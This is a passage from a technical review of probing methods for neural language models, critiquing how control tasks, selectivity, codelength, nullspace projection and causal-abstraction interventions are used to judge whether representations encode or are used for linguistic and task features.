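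Under every measure, BERT is ahead of fastText for English tags, fastText is ahead of BERT for Turkish tags, and BERT is never behind on dependency labels. The Bayesian evidence gives the same results for Turkish tags and dependency labels, as do the losses of the best probes in the earlier experiments on eleven languages. The Turkish result therefore doesn't depend on one way of measuring complexity. It may still depend on the network, because all of these experiments used multilingual BERT, which has to cover many languages, rather than a BERT model trained only on Turkish.

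## Can the control tasks used on large language models detect memorisation?

A control task can detect memorisation only if labels memorised in training can help the probe on the test set. In Hewitt and Liang's version, each word type keeps one random label throughout the text, so a probe can learn the label of "ran" from the training sentences and reuse it on the test sentences. Some recent experiments instead probe whole questions or passages and give each one its own random label. The training questions and passages don't appear in the test set, so memorising their labels can't help the probe there.

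We can work out the score on such a control without running it. Suppose the experimenter draws label $c$ with probability $\pi_c$, independently for each example, and the probe predicts $c$ for a share $q_c$ of the test examples. Its expected accuracy is

$$\sum_c q_c\, \pi_c.$$

If there are $K$ equally likely labels, this equals $1/K$ whatever the probe predicts. A linear probe gets $1/K$, and so does an MLP that has memorised every training label. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, so for any two probes $A$ and $B$ the expected difference in selectivity is just the difference in accuracy on the real task:

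$$S_A - S_B = R_A - R_B.$$

A ranking reversal can only come from random variation. The nearly constant control accuracy in *Refit the Probe* is an example.

For a control to measure memorisation, its random labels must be assigned to something that occurs in both the training and the test data, such as a word, a position or a source. In the treebank experiments, nearly every test word also occurred in training. When each question gets its own random label, no labelled item occurs in both sets, so the control cannot measure memorisation.

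### Random answers to multiple-choice questions

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, used a control of this kind on a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Before answering, the model generates a few extra vectors, called latents, and feeds them back to itself as input. An additional training loss pulls the latents towards the vectors of the relevant part of the image. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a probe can read the answer from the latents, or only from the state that produces the answer.

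They trained five variants of the model and, for each, linear probes to predict the answer letter, A to D, for the 191 questions of V*Bench, a test of visual search in cluttered scenes. The table gives the probes' accuracy on held-out questions, and the loss at the answering state converted to bits per question. The last column is for a probe on the average of the question's token vectors.

| Variant | Answering state (%) | Loss there (bits) | Latent (%) | Question tokens (%) |
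|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.1 | 1.66 | 32.5 | 54.4 |
| Noise added in training | 66.0 | 1.89 | 41.9 | 57.5 |
| Latent loss removed midway | 64.9 | 1.62 | 33.0 | 62.2 |
| Two-stage latents | 50.2 | 2.82 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| Three-stage latents | 48.7 | 2.79 | 34.6 | 43.9 |

The control task assigned each question a random letter. Zhang and colleagues report a selectivity above 25 points at the answering state for every variant, and below 10 points at the latent. They conclude that the probe's capacity alone can't explain its accuracy at the answering state.

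The control can't support that conclusion, because its expected accuracy is 25% for a probe of any capacity. A selectivity above 25 points means only that the probe got about half the questions right or better. The reported figures also depend on luck, since with 191 questions the control accuracy has a standard deviation of about three points. For the three-stage variant, selectivity can exceed 25 points only if the control probe scored below 23.7%. For the variant with added noise, a selectivity below 10 points at the latent requires a control accuracy above 31.9%, which is possible but odd, as it is more than two standard deviations above chance.

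The random letters were also equally likely, whereas 71 of the real answers are A, 70 are B, 27 are C and 23 are D. A probe that always predicts A gets 37.2% of the real answers right, so it would have a selectivity of about 12 points without using the vectors. Hewitt and Liang avoided this by drawing their labels in proportion to the real frequencies.

The 37.2% figure is a better check on the latents than the control is. Four of the five probes on latents score below it and the fifth scores less than five points above it, so the claim that the latents hold little about the answer still holds. The probe on the question's tokens is a harder test for the answering state. In the variant whose latent loss the experimenters removed midway, it comes within 2.7 points of the probe on the answering state, so the answering state adds little there. This doesn't show that a probe could guess the answers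 from the question's wording, because the token vectors may already contain information from the image.

### More dimensions than examples

Each vector in this experiment has 2,048 numbers, and each probe trained on only about 153 questions. A linear probe with $d$ weights can generally fit any two-way labelling of $d$ examples perfectly, and about half of all random labellings of $2d$ examples. With 153 questions, a linear probe can therefore fit random letters as easily as real ones. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was bad at memorising partly because it had 1,024 numbers per vector and close to a million training tokens. With a small set of long vectors, we can't trust a linear probe for the usual reason, that it is too weak to learn the task itself.

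Fitting so few examples so closely makes a probe overconfident, which hurts its loss more than its accuracy. A chance-level score on a control task would not reveal this. An experimenter who knows only how often each letter occurs needs 1.83 bits per question. The probe for the two-stage variant gets half the answers right but has a loss of 2.82 bits, more than the 2 bits needed to send each letter with no information at all. Accuracy and loss also rank the variants differently. The variant with added noise is about a point more accurate than the one whose latent loss was removed, but its loss is higher, 1.89 bits against 1.62.

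*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) recommends checking for this directly by projecting the vectors onto random subspaces of 16, 64 and 256 dimensions and repeating the probing. A result that exists only because there are more dimensions than examples should then disappear.

Braun also draws a random label for each example, but uses these labels to detect leakage, a purpose that suits them. A probe can beat chance on such labels only if information has leaked from the test examples into training, usually because the experimenter standardised the data or divided it into folds incorrectly. Drawing the labels many times instead of once turns this into a permutation test, which shows how high a probe can score by luck. Braun's version trains a new probe for each draw. In simulations with no signal to find, it gave false positives 2 to 2.5% of the time. Resampling the questions while keeping the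 same trained probe gave them up to 8.7% of the time, above the intended 5%, because it does not account for how much the probe varies from one training set to another.

### One random label per position

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has a control in which memorising helps the probe. In the experiment, a language model first writes out its reasoning step by step. The experimenters copy the activations at one token of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model must answer immediately. If the second run gives the correct answer, they label that token's representation "recovering", and otherwise "failed". A linear probe then predicts the label from the representation.

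Tokens early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by detecting a token's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate there. The experimenters built two controls against this. In one, all tokens at a given position get the same random label, so the tenth token might count as "recovering" for every question. In the other, they shuffle the real labels among tokens at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between label and question.

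They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen recovering token a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The figures are averages over 25 reasoning tasks.

| Model and layer | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 | 0.819 | 0.625 | 0.551 |
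| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 29 | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 31 | 0.838 | 0.620 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 25 | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Positions recur from one question to the next, so both controls can detect memorisation, and the probes beat chance on both. The controls differ in the best score a probe could reach. A probe that could read the exact position from the vector could learn every random position label and score close to 1, but on the shuffled labels it could do no better than the success rate of each position. This lower maximum partly explains the lower scores in the last column, so the larger selectivity that results (0.284 against 0.221 on layer 29) doesn't mean that the probe passed a harder test.

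These controls have enough power to change rankings. On layer 29 of Llama, the probe for Multistep Arithmetic has a much higher AUROC than the probe for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (0.879 against 0.773). But the random position labels are also far easier to learn on Multistep Arithmetic (about 0.75 against 0.55). Selectivity therefore puts GSM8K ahead, at 0.219 against 0.132, and the shuffled labels give the same order. AUROC alone overstates how much better the Multistep Arithmetic probe reads anything specific to the question. The position labels may be easier to learn on Multistep Arithmetic because its reasoning follows a more regular layout, which would make a token's position easier to read off.

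The experimenters also put all the tokens of a question in either the training data or the test data. Llama's 25 tasks supply 1.77 million vectors per layer, but these come from only 9,120 questions, and most tasks have 250 questions. Vectors from the same reasoning text resemble each other, so if a question's tokens had appeared in both sets, a probe could have identified the question and memorised how often its tokens succeed, which neither position control would have detected.

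Neither control assigns labels to words. A token that contains a number may recover the answer more often than "the" does, and a probe could learn this in training and apply it to new questions. The resulting gain would then count as selectivity. Measuring that gain would require a third control that gives each word type a random label.

The study also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks. For both models, the probes beat chance in 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks. The experimenters had drawn the random position labels separately for each task, so one task's labels were unrelated to another's, and they left this control out. They kept the shuffled labels, whose control probes scored only 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen on new tasks, leaving an average selectivity of 0.145 and 0.123. The low control scores suggest that success rates by position don't carry over well from one task to the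 next, or that the probe's way of reading position doesn't.

### Word sequences that never recur

Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem when they probed Pythia models for statistics about word sequences. No sequence in their test set occurs in the training set, and, as described earlier, the control $R^2$ was negative, which made selectivity higher than the real score. This increase grows as the probe memorises more, although memorisation should lower selectivity.

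Suppose the control probe's predictions $\hat{y}_c$ for new sequences have the right average but no relation to their random target values $y$. The squared error is then the variance of the targets plus the variance of the predictions, which gives

$$R^2_{\text{control}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}_c)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)} = -\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}_c)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

A probe that learns nothing from the random targets always predicts their average and gets a control $R^2$ of 0. A probe that memorises the random targets of its training sequences makes predictions that vary widely on new ones, and gets a negative score. If the variance of its predictions is half that of the targets, its control $R^2$ is −0.5, and subtracting this from a real $R^2$ of 0.7 gives a selectivity of 1.2. Selectivity was supposed to penalise memorisation, but here it rewards it. Wang and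 colleagues report selectivity above 1 for some of these tasks, although $R^2$ itself can't exceed 1.

The control also misses the memorising that the data still allow. Wang and colleagues kept a word pair in the test set only if both of its words occurred in training. The target for a pair is how likely the second word is after the first, on a log scale, and this splits exactly into two parts:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1}).$$

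The target for a pair of words has two parts: how common the second word is, and how much the previous word changes that, which is the pointwise mutual information. The first part is the same every time the second word occurs, so a probe can learn it word by word. For Pythia-410M, the best $R^2$ across layers is 0.835 for the whole target but 0.644 for the second part alone. For sequences of three words, the figures are 0.758 and 0.157. The frequencies of words and shorter sequences probably account for much of the higher scores. A control could give every word its own random number and use the sum of the two numbers as the target for each pair. This would show how well the probe can look up a value for each word.

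Their experiment on subject-verb agreement has a better design. The probe sees the vector at the end of a sentence's opening and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. Between one and four distracting nouns separate the subject from the verb. No opening occurs in both the training and the test data, but Wang and colleagues assigned the random labels according to the opening's last token, and last tokens do recur. They also calculated that a simple lookup, which predicts the usual verb form after that last token, is right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always predicting a plural. An accuracy of 85% would therefore sound impressive but require no knowledge of the subject.

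### Fewer dimensions and scrambled training data

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, trained linear probes to detect four abstract concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) in short passages that another language model had written. They paired passages that contained a concept with passages that didn't, and generated both passages in each pair from the same sentence template so that sentence structure wouldn't reveal the label.

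One of Abdelwahab and colleagues' controls scrambles the training data, either the labels or the input text, and then tests the probe on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer of all seven models, which they take to show that the probes are not themselves learning the concepts. But on a balanced test set, a probe trained on random labels will be right half the time on average, however much it memorised. Hewitt and Liang at least score the probe on the random labels it had a chance to learn, whereas no probe trained on random labels can be expected to predict the real ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues are more careful in their limitations section, where they grant that part of the accuracy may come from the probe.

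Their other control is more informative. Before probing, they shrank each vector with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and tried sizes from a single number up to the full length. They computed these directions from the sentence templates, not from the labelled passages. The table shows accuracy for ambition in Llama 3 8B by the number of weights in the probe.

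| Layer | 20 weights | 40 weights | 80 weights | 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 15 | 74% | 78% | 80% | 91% |
| 32 | 73% | 84% | 88% | 92% |

Restricting the probe to 80 weights does limit memorisation. The full probe had about 8,300 training passages, few enough that it could have perfectly fitted roughly one in eight random labellings. A probe with 80 weights could do the same for only about 160 passages. The smaller probe's 80% accuracy on layer 15 must therefore rest on some regularity, although the full probe's accuracy on unseen passages already implied this.

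The drop from 91% to 80% is harder to interpret. The full probe may have learned extra patterns from its labels, or the analysis may have discarded directions that vary little overall but matter for ambition. The number of weights also changes the ranking of the layers. Layer 1 is slightly ahead of layer 15 with 80 weights, but ten points behind with all 4,096. Experimenters who use only small probes would therefore locate ambition earlier in the network than those who allow larger ones.

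Neither control accounts for vocabulary, the most obvious thing that recurs between passages. A passage about ambition is likely to contain words such as "aim", and a probe can learn which words go with the label. Abdelwahab and colleagues found that a probe on the average of the layer 0 vectors, which contain no context, detects ambition with 87% accuracy. That is much closer to the 91% from layer 15 than to the 50% from the scrambled data.

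They argue that the later layers do more than add up words, citing a further test on 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences express the concept. The probe's output on the latest token rises and falls with those two sentences, while its output on the average of all tokens so far does not. This is some evidence that the network keeps track of the concept, but the average was bound to do badly once most of its words came from unrelated sentences. Averaging the word vectors of only the current sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

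### When the two sets of text differ

Vocabulary is a still bigger problem in Braun's application, which is detecting *contamination*, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe has to separate suspect questions from questions the model can't have seen, and if the two sets come from different dates or sources, it can do so by topic and style. Braun cites an earlier activation probe that scored an AUROC of 69.8 (out of 100) on Wikipedia texts divided by date. The same method scored only 54.0 and 51.9 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on part of a benchmark, with no division by date.

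Random labels can't reveal this, because they break the label's link to the source as well as to everything else. Braun instead compares the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features, such as averaged layer 0 vectors, short character sequences, text length and punctuation, and how predictable the text is to a different model. The probe's *excess separability* is how much better it performs than this baseline.

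Braun's simulations show that subtracting a baseline can do more harm than good. The simulated model had seen none of the questions, so a sound test should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

| Dimensions in the baseline | Accuracy of the baseline | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The false alarms are for the largest excess of probe accuracy over baseline accuracy across all layers. The activation vectors had 96 dimensions throughout. With few examples, a baseline with more dimensions learns the same surface difference less well, so its accuracy falls and the probe seems to have found something extra. Comparing a probe with a baseline of a different size therefore confuses what the inputs contain with how easy they are to learn from. A control task with random labels avoids this particular fault because it uses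 the same vectors and probe.

Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes from layer to layer, using weights that sum to zero so that the baseline cancels out. This requires an estimate of how accuracy would change with depth without contamination, which Braun gets by splitting the unseen questions into two groups with different surface features. The method worked in the simulations. In four tests on real models that researchers had deliberately contaminated, the estimate's variation between splits was 1.30 to 1.56 times the test's own random variation. Once Braun allowed for this, the one result that had looked significant ($p = 0.0075$) no longer was ($p = 0.0745$), and the method found no contamination even in these models. Control scores are also estimates, so any claim that one selectivity is higher than another should account for their uncertainty.

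### Linear against non-linear probes

These five studies train only linear probes, so their results can't show whether the 2019 reversal, in which the MLP was slightly more accurate but much less selective, also occurs in their settings. Whether it could occur depends on their control designs.

| Study | What gets a random label | Does it recur in the test data? | Ranking of a linear probe and an MLP by selectivity |
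|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | each question | no | same as by accuracy |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues | each training passage | no | same as by accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, word statistics | each word sequence | no | favours the probe with the more variable control predictions |
| Wang and colleagues, verb agreement | last token of the opening | yes | can reverse |
| *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* | each position | yes | can reverse |

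On the word statistics, an MLP that memorised the random targets would probably be more selective than a linear probe, the opposite of the ELMo result. Experimenters who found this might conclude that MLPs are more trustworthy probes for large models, even though only the control had changed.

Li and Subramani's comparison on 25 transformer models is more informative because it assigns random labels to word forms, which recur. As an earlier section reported, the reversal reappeared there for lexemes, though not in every language. Their MLP was small, and Hewitt and Liang's results suggest that a small MLP would narrow the gap.

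*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This doesn't follow when the control task assigns a random label to each question or passage, because any probe with high accuracy on unseen examples will then have high selectivity, including one that looks up telltale words. Even when the control task assigns random labels to words or positions, a highly selective probe could have learned a shortcut from something else that recurs, such as the topic.

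## Does a good score show that the model uses the concept?

A highly selective probe may still detect a property that the network computes but never uses. To check, researchers need either a network for which they already know which properties it must use, or a way to delete the property and see how the network's output changes. Most of the experiments below report probe accuracy rather than selectivity, but selectivity can often be roughly estimated.

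### Properties that the training task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large dataset, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this data, so it can't help a network choose between the three answers. They built two similar datasets, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs from the full dataset.

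They then trained an MLP probe with 200 hidden units to predict tense or number from each network's sentence vectors. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy (%) for the ordinary training data, then for the data in which the property never varies. Guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors, pretrained | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
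| LSTM average, pretrained word vectors | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| Sum of word vectors, random start | 61.3 / 61.4 | 67.3 / 67.0 | 63.6 / 63.8 |
| LSTM average, random start | 63.8 / 63.1 | 68.5 / 69.1 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

The probes were about equally accurate whether or not the property varied in the model's training data. Much of their accuracy comes from pretrained word vectors, since it drops sharply when the word vectors start out random.

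Selectivity would not have shown that these properties were unneeded. Ravichander and colleagues put each word that carries the property in only one of the training and test sets, so a probe can't gain by memorising those words. A control with one random label per word would therefore score about 50%, and selectivity for tense would be about 33 points for the averaging LSTM under both kinds of training.

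The experiment has two weaknesses. Ravichander and colleagues identified tense and number with automatic rules that agree with the probing dataset's labels only 88 to 89% of the time, so the data probably still included some sentences with the other value. We also don't know whether the ordinary data requires tense. Perhaps neither network needed it, in which case we would expect equal probe accuracy.

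Ravichander and colleagues avoid both problems with an artificial task. The network receives two strings of letters, each starting with *a* or *b*, and must predict whether their first letters match. In one version, they inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* doesn't affect the answer, yet a probe could predict well above chance whether a string contained one.

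Shrinking the network from 600 hidden units to as few as 10 barely changed its accuracy on the task, but made *c* harder to detect. Networks with spare capacity apparently keep information that the task doesn't require. Larger probes did not necessarily detect *c* better, so penalising the probe's capacity would have made little difference to the score.

### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct test is to delete a property from the representation and measure what happens to the network's own task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, whose task is to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed from every vector the directions that the probe used. If $W$ is the probe's matrix, they replaced each vector $h$ with its projection onto the space where

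$$W h = 0,$$

so that this probe's weighted sums no longer carry any information. They trained a new probe on the altered vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a fresh probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. The method is called *iterative nullspace projection*.

Each round removes as many directions as there are labels. For 12 coarse part-of-speech tags, the procedure took 22 rounds and removed 264 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Losing that many dimensions could lower any network's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows results for BERT's last layer. BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly before any removal, because in this version the input includes the word to be predicted.

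| Property | Directions removed | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Words right, random removal (%) | Words right, property removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part-of-speech tags | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tags | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
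| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe detects phrase boundaries about 25 points better than guessing, but removing that information from BERT's representations did not hurt its predictions. BERT seems to use parts of speech at this layer, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The damage was greatest for words such as conjunctions, particles and determiners. In the sentences that Elazar and colleagues inspected after the removal, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a".

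The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker. Removing 738 of 768 dimensions at random reduces accuracy to 12%, and removing the dimensions that encode the labels reduces it by only another five points. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, both removals gave an accuracy of 4.67%. They nevertheless conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction.

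They also report that a probe's accuracy doesn't correlate with the importance of the property (rank correlation 0.085). With six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant, so this test could only have detected a very strong relationship. The correlation also depends on how accuracy is measured, and rises to 0.77 if we subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. But ranking the properties by the damage from removing them gives the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, so the higher correlation isn't good evidence that probes predict use either. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance because the amount removed differs so much.

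The example of phrase boundaries is more convincing than the correlation because it doesn't depend on a ranking, but it covers only one layer and only information that a linear probe can read. When the word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries from middle layers reduced BERT's accuracy somewhat, so BERT may use them in those layers but not in the last one.

Comparing layers shows a similar mismatch. With the word hidden, removing coarse part-of-speech tags hurt BERT most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read the tags accurately only towards the last layers. With the word visible, probes read the tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them hurt BERT most at layer 11. Ranking layers by probe accuracy would not have identified the layers where removal matters most.

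Elazar and colleagues also tried removing the directions that a probe uses to predict Hewitt and Liang's random tags. This hurt BERT less than removing the directions for the real tags, but more than removing random directions. They argue that random tags are a poor control here because predicting a word's random tag requires recognising the word, which BERT also needs to do to predict words. Selectivity counts word recognition against a representation, so it may penalise information that a language model uses.

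### What a refitted probe still finds

A version of this experiment that needs less computation removes only the direction the probe found and checks whether the network's accuracy drops. *Refit the Probe* shows that removing this direction doesn't remove the property. Its networks learned three tasks in which the answer at each position is a running state. One is parity, the odd-or-even task described earlier. In bracket matching, the state is the number of open brackets. In the third task, each symbol rearranges three objects, and the state is the combined rearrangement so far, one of six possibilities.

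These networks must compute the state, because it is the answer. On parity, linear probes on the last layer were 99.9% accurate for a transformer and 99.8% accurate for Mamba, a recurrent alternative to transformers. The control probes' accuracy stayed near 50%, so selectivity was almost as high as it can be on a task with two answers.

The study then deleted the probe's direction from the activations and trained a fresh probe on what remained. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 for a transformer on brackets and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. Accuracy also recovered with a fresh probe after the study deleted every direction in the first probe's matrix.

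A vector with two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a network stores the same answer $y$ twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe can still read the answer. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network could work without $y$.

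It is unclear how much damage a single direction did on parity, because the main text reports a drop of no more than 4.9%, while an appendix reports 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The refitting result doesn't depend on which is right.

The study then used Elazar and colleagues' repeated removal, with a limit of 100 directions in networks that have 128 per layer. The table gives some results for the four-layer networks. The loss is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

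| Task and network | Directions removed | Accuracy of a fresh probe | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Rearrangement, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

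The study concludes that the networks depend on the representations that the probes read. By its own standard, the test is clean only where a new probe falls to chance. Only three of the 15 combinations of task and network met that standard without hitting the limit: Mamba and Mamba-2 on parity, and Mamba-2 on rearrangements. The LSTM lost almost all its performance on parity even though a new probe could still read the state 86% of the time, so its failure doesn't show that the state was missing.

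Mamba-2 gives the clearest evidence of use, with losses of 97% and 98%. Results for Mamba on parity varied a lot between training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions left a fresh probe at chance, but the network still solved the task. This kind of removal only deletes what linear probes can find, so the network may have kept the state in a form that they can't read.

The most accurate probe and the most damaging deletion also occur at different layers in larger pretrained models. After fine-tuning on brackets, a 12-layer Pythia model was easiest to probe at layer 11 (98.8%), but deleting the probe's direction lowered performance most at layer 7, by about 30 points. In a 24-layer Mamba model, the probe did best at layer 23, where deleting its direction lowered performance by less than a point, compared with 46 points at layer 19. Each test deleted only one direction, so the results show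 how sensitive each layer is to that deletion, but they don't show whether the model needs the state there.

### Interventions that are too flexible

Some researchers go further and try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The method is called *causal abstraction*, and an example from Sutter and colleagues shows how it works. The input has four parts, and the task is to say whether

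$$(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4),$$

meaning that the two pairs are either both equal or both unequal. A simple algorithm first works out whether the left pair is equal, then does the same for the right pair, then compares the two results.

Suppose both pairs are equal, so the answer is "yes". If we overwrite the algorithm's result for the left pair with the result from an input whose left pair is unequal, the answer becomes "no". If the network works the same way, we should be able to overwrite some part of its activations with the same effect.

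That part need not be a set of individual neurons, so researchers search for an *alignment map* $\phi$, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations. They decide in advance which coordinates of $\phi(h)$ stand for the left pair's result. For a base input and a source input, they compute

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}}) \text{ with the chosen coordinates from } \phi(h_{\text{source}})\big),$$

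put $h'$ back into the network and let it finish. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The score is *interchange-intervention accuracy*, the share of new overwriting experiments in which they match.

The map plays the role of the probe here, and the experimenter can likewise credit the network with computation that the map does. If every input has its own activation vector, a powerful enough map can recover the whole input from that vector and compute the algorithm's intermediate results itself. If each possible answer also has an activation in the layer that leads to it, the map can choose an activation that produces the required answer. Sutter and colleagues' theorem that any algorithm can match any network rests mainly on these two assumptions, and it also assumes that the network solves the task.

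In their experiments, a small network trained on the equality task matched the algorithm much less well at its third layer than at earlier ones when the map was linear. With a nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so the difference that had seemed to show where the computation happened disappeared. The nonlinear map even reached more than 80% on a network with random weights. However, an algorithm that copies the first part of the input stayed near 50% with every map, and further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for it.

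In the experiments with sentences about two people, the smallest Pythia language models never learned to name the right person, but a nonlinear map could still align them with the algorithm. The complexity needed for a match was informative, because for the largest model an eight-layer map gave a match at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers gave a perfect match only later.

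When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the maps no longer worked well. A map that has learned what to do for each name is much like a probe that looks up each word, and testing on unseen items exposes both. Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues had already applied Hewitt and Liang's control task to causal abstraction in 2024.

Interventions therefore don't remove the need to limit the probe's complexity. Sutter and colleagues recommend a linear map if there is reason to believe the network stores the feature linearly. Otherwise, they expect some trade-off between accuracy and complexity, as with probes. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so they too may have learned part of the task.

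### Does codelength predict what a model will rely on?

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether description length predicts which of two features a network comes to rely on during *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a new task. The *target* feature always determines the correct label. The *spurious* feature usually occurs with the target in training but has no necessary connection to the label.

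For example, the network must classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The target feature is that the verb agrees with its subject, as "wound" agrees with "teachers" in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". The spurious feature is that the noun just before the verb, here "lawyer", is singular. If every grammatical training sentence has a singular noun there and no ungrammatical one does, the network could learn either rule. Replacing "wound" with "wounds" gives a sentence that has the spurious feature but not the target, so how the network classifies it shows which rule it follows.

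Lovering and colleagues measured the online codelength of each feature and compared the two by the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{spurious})}{\mathrm{MDL}(\text{target})}.$$

A high ratio means that the target is relatively easy to extract. They expected a network to need fewer counterexamples, such as the sentence with "wounds", to learn the target when the ratio is high.

They first tried this on sequences of ten numbers, using an LSTM trained from scratch. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contains a 2, and its codelength was about 0.4 kilobits.

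| Target feature | Codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 176 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242 |
| The first and last numbers are the same | 398 |

When the target was whether the sequence contains a 1, the network learned to ignore the 2 as soon as 0.1% of the training data were counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers match, it kept relying on the 2 even when a large part of the training data contradicted it. (The codelengths were computed on 200,000 examples with two possible labels, so the uniform code is 200 kilobits. The last two features took more bits than that because the classifiers overfitted.)

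They then fine-tuned BERT, T5, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM with pretrained word vectors on 20 datasets like the one about verb agreement. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples that made the network almost perfect. The rank correlation between that share and the ratio was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and between −0.50 and −0.74 for the other three. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the network needed. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, the network learned the right rule even without counterexamples.

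Accuracy couldn't have predicted this, because it hardly differed between the features. When Lovering and colleagues tested the target features alone, BERT and T5 got more than 99% right on all 20 datasets. The codelengths did differ, because they also reflect how much data the network needed to reach that accuracy. This is the strongest evidence that either score, selectivity or description length, captures information about use that accuracy misses. A measure based on validation loss gave similar results, though, so description length may not be the only score that works.

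Ordinary probing freezes the network, but Lovering and colleagues measured codelength while the whole network learned to detect the feature, much as it does in the fine-tuning they wanted to predict. Their result shows that if a network quickly learns a feature when trained on it alone, it will also tend to choose that feature when another is available. It doesn't show that a small probe on frozen representations, as in Voita and Titov's experiments, would predict the choice equally well. The result also concerns features that a network takes up in later training, whereas most probing studies are about features it already uses.

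Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a network to rely on a feature. One test would be to make a feature easier to extract by first training the network on a related task, and then check whether the network relies on it more.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same ratio to GPT-2 and found a similar preference when fine-tuning uses rewards instead of labelled examples. *MultiContrievers* (2024), which uses codelength to study text-retrieval models, cites a 2022 finding that the ease of extracting gender from a language model predicts its gender bias when it links pronouns to people or classifies biographies.

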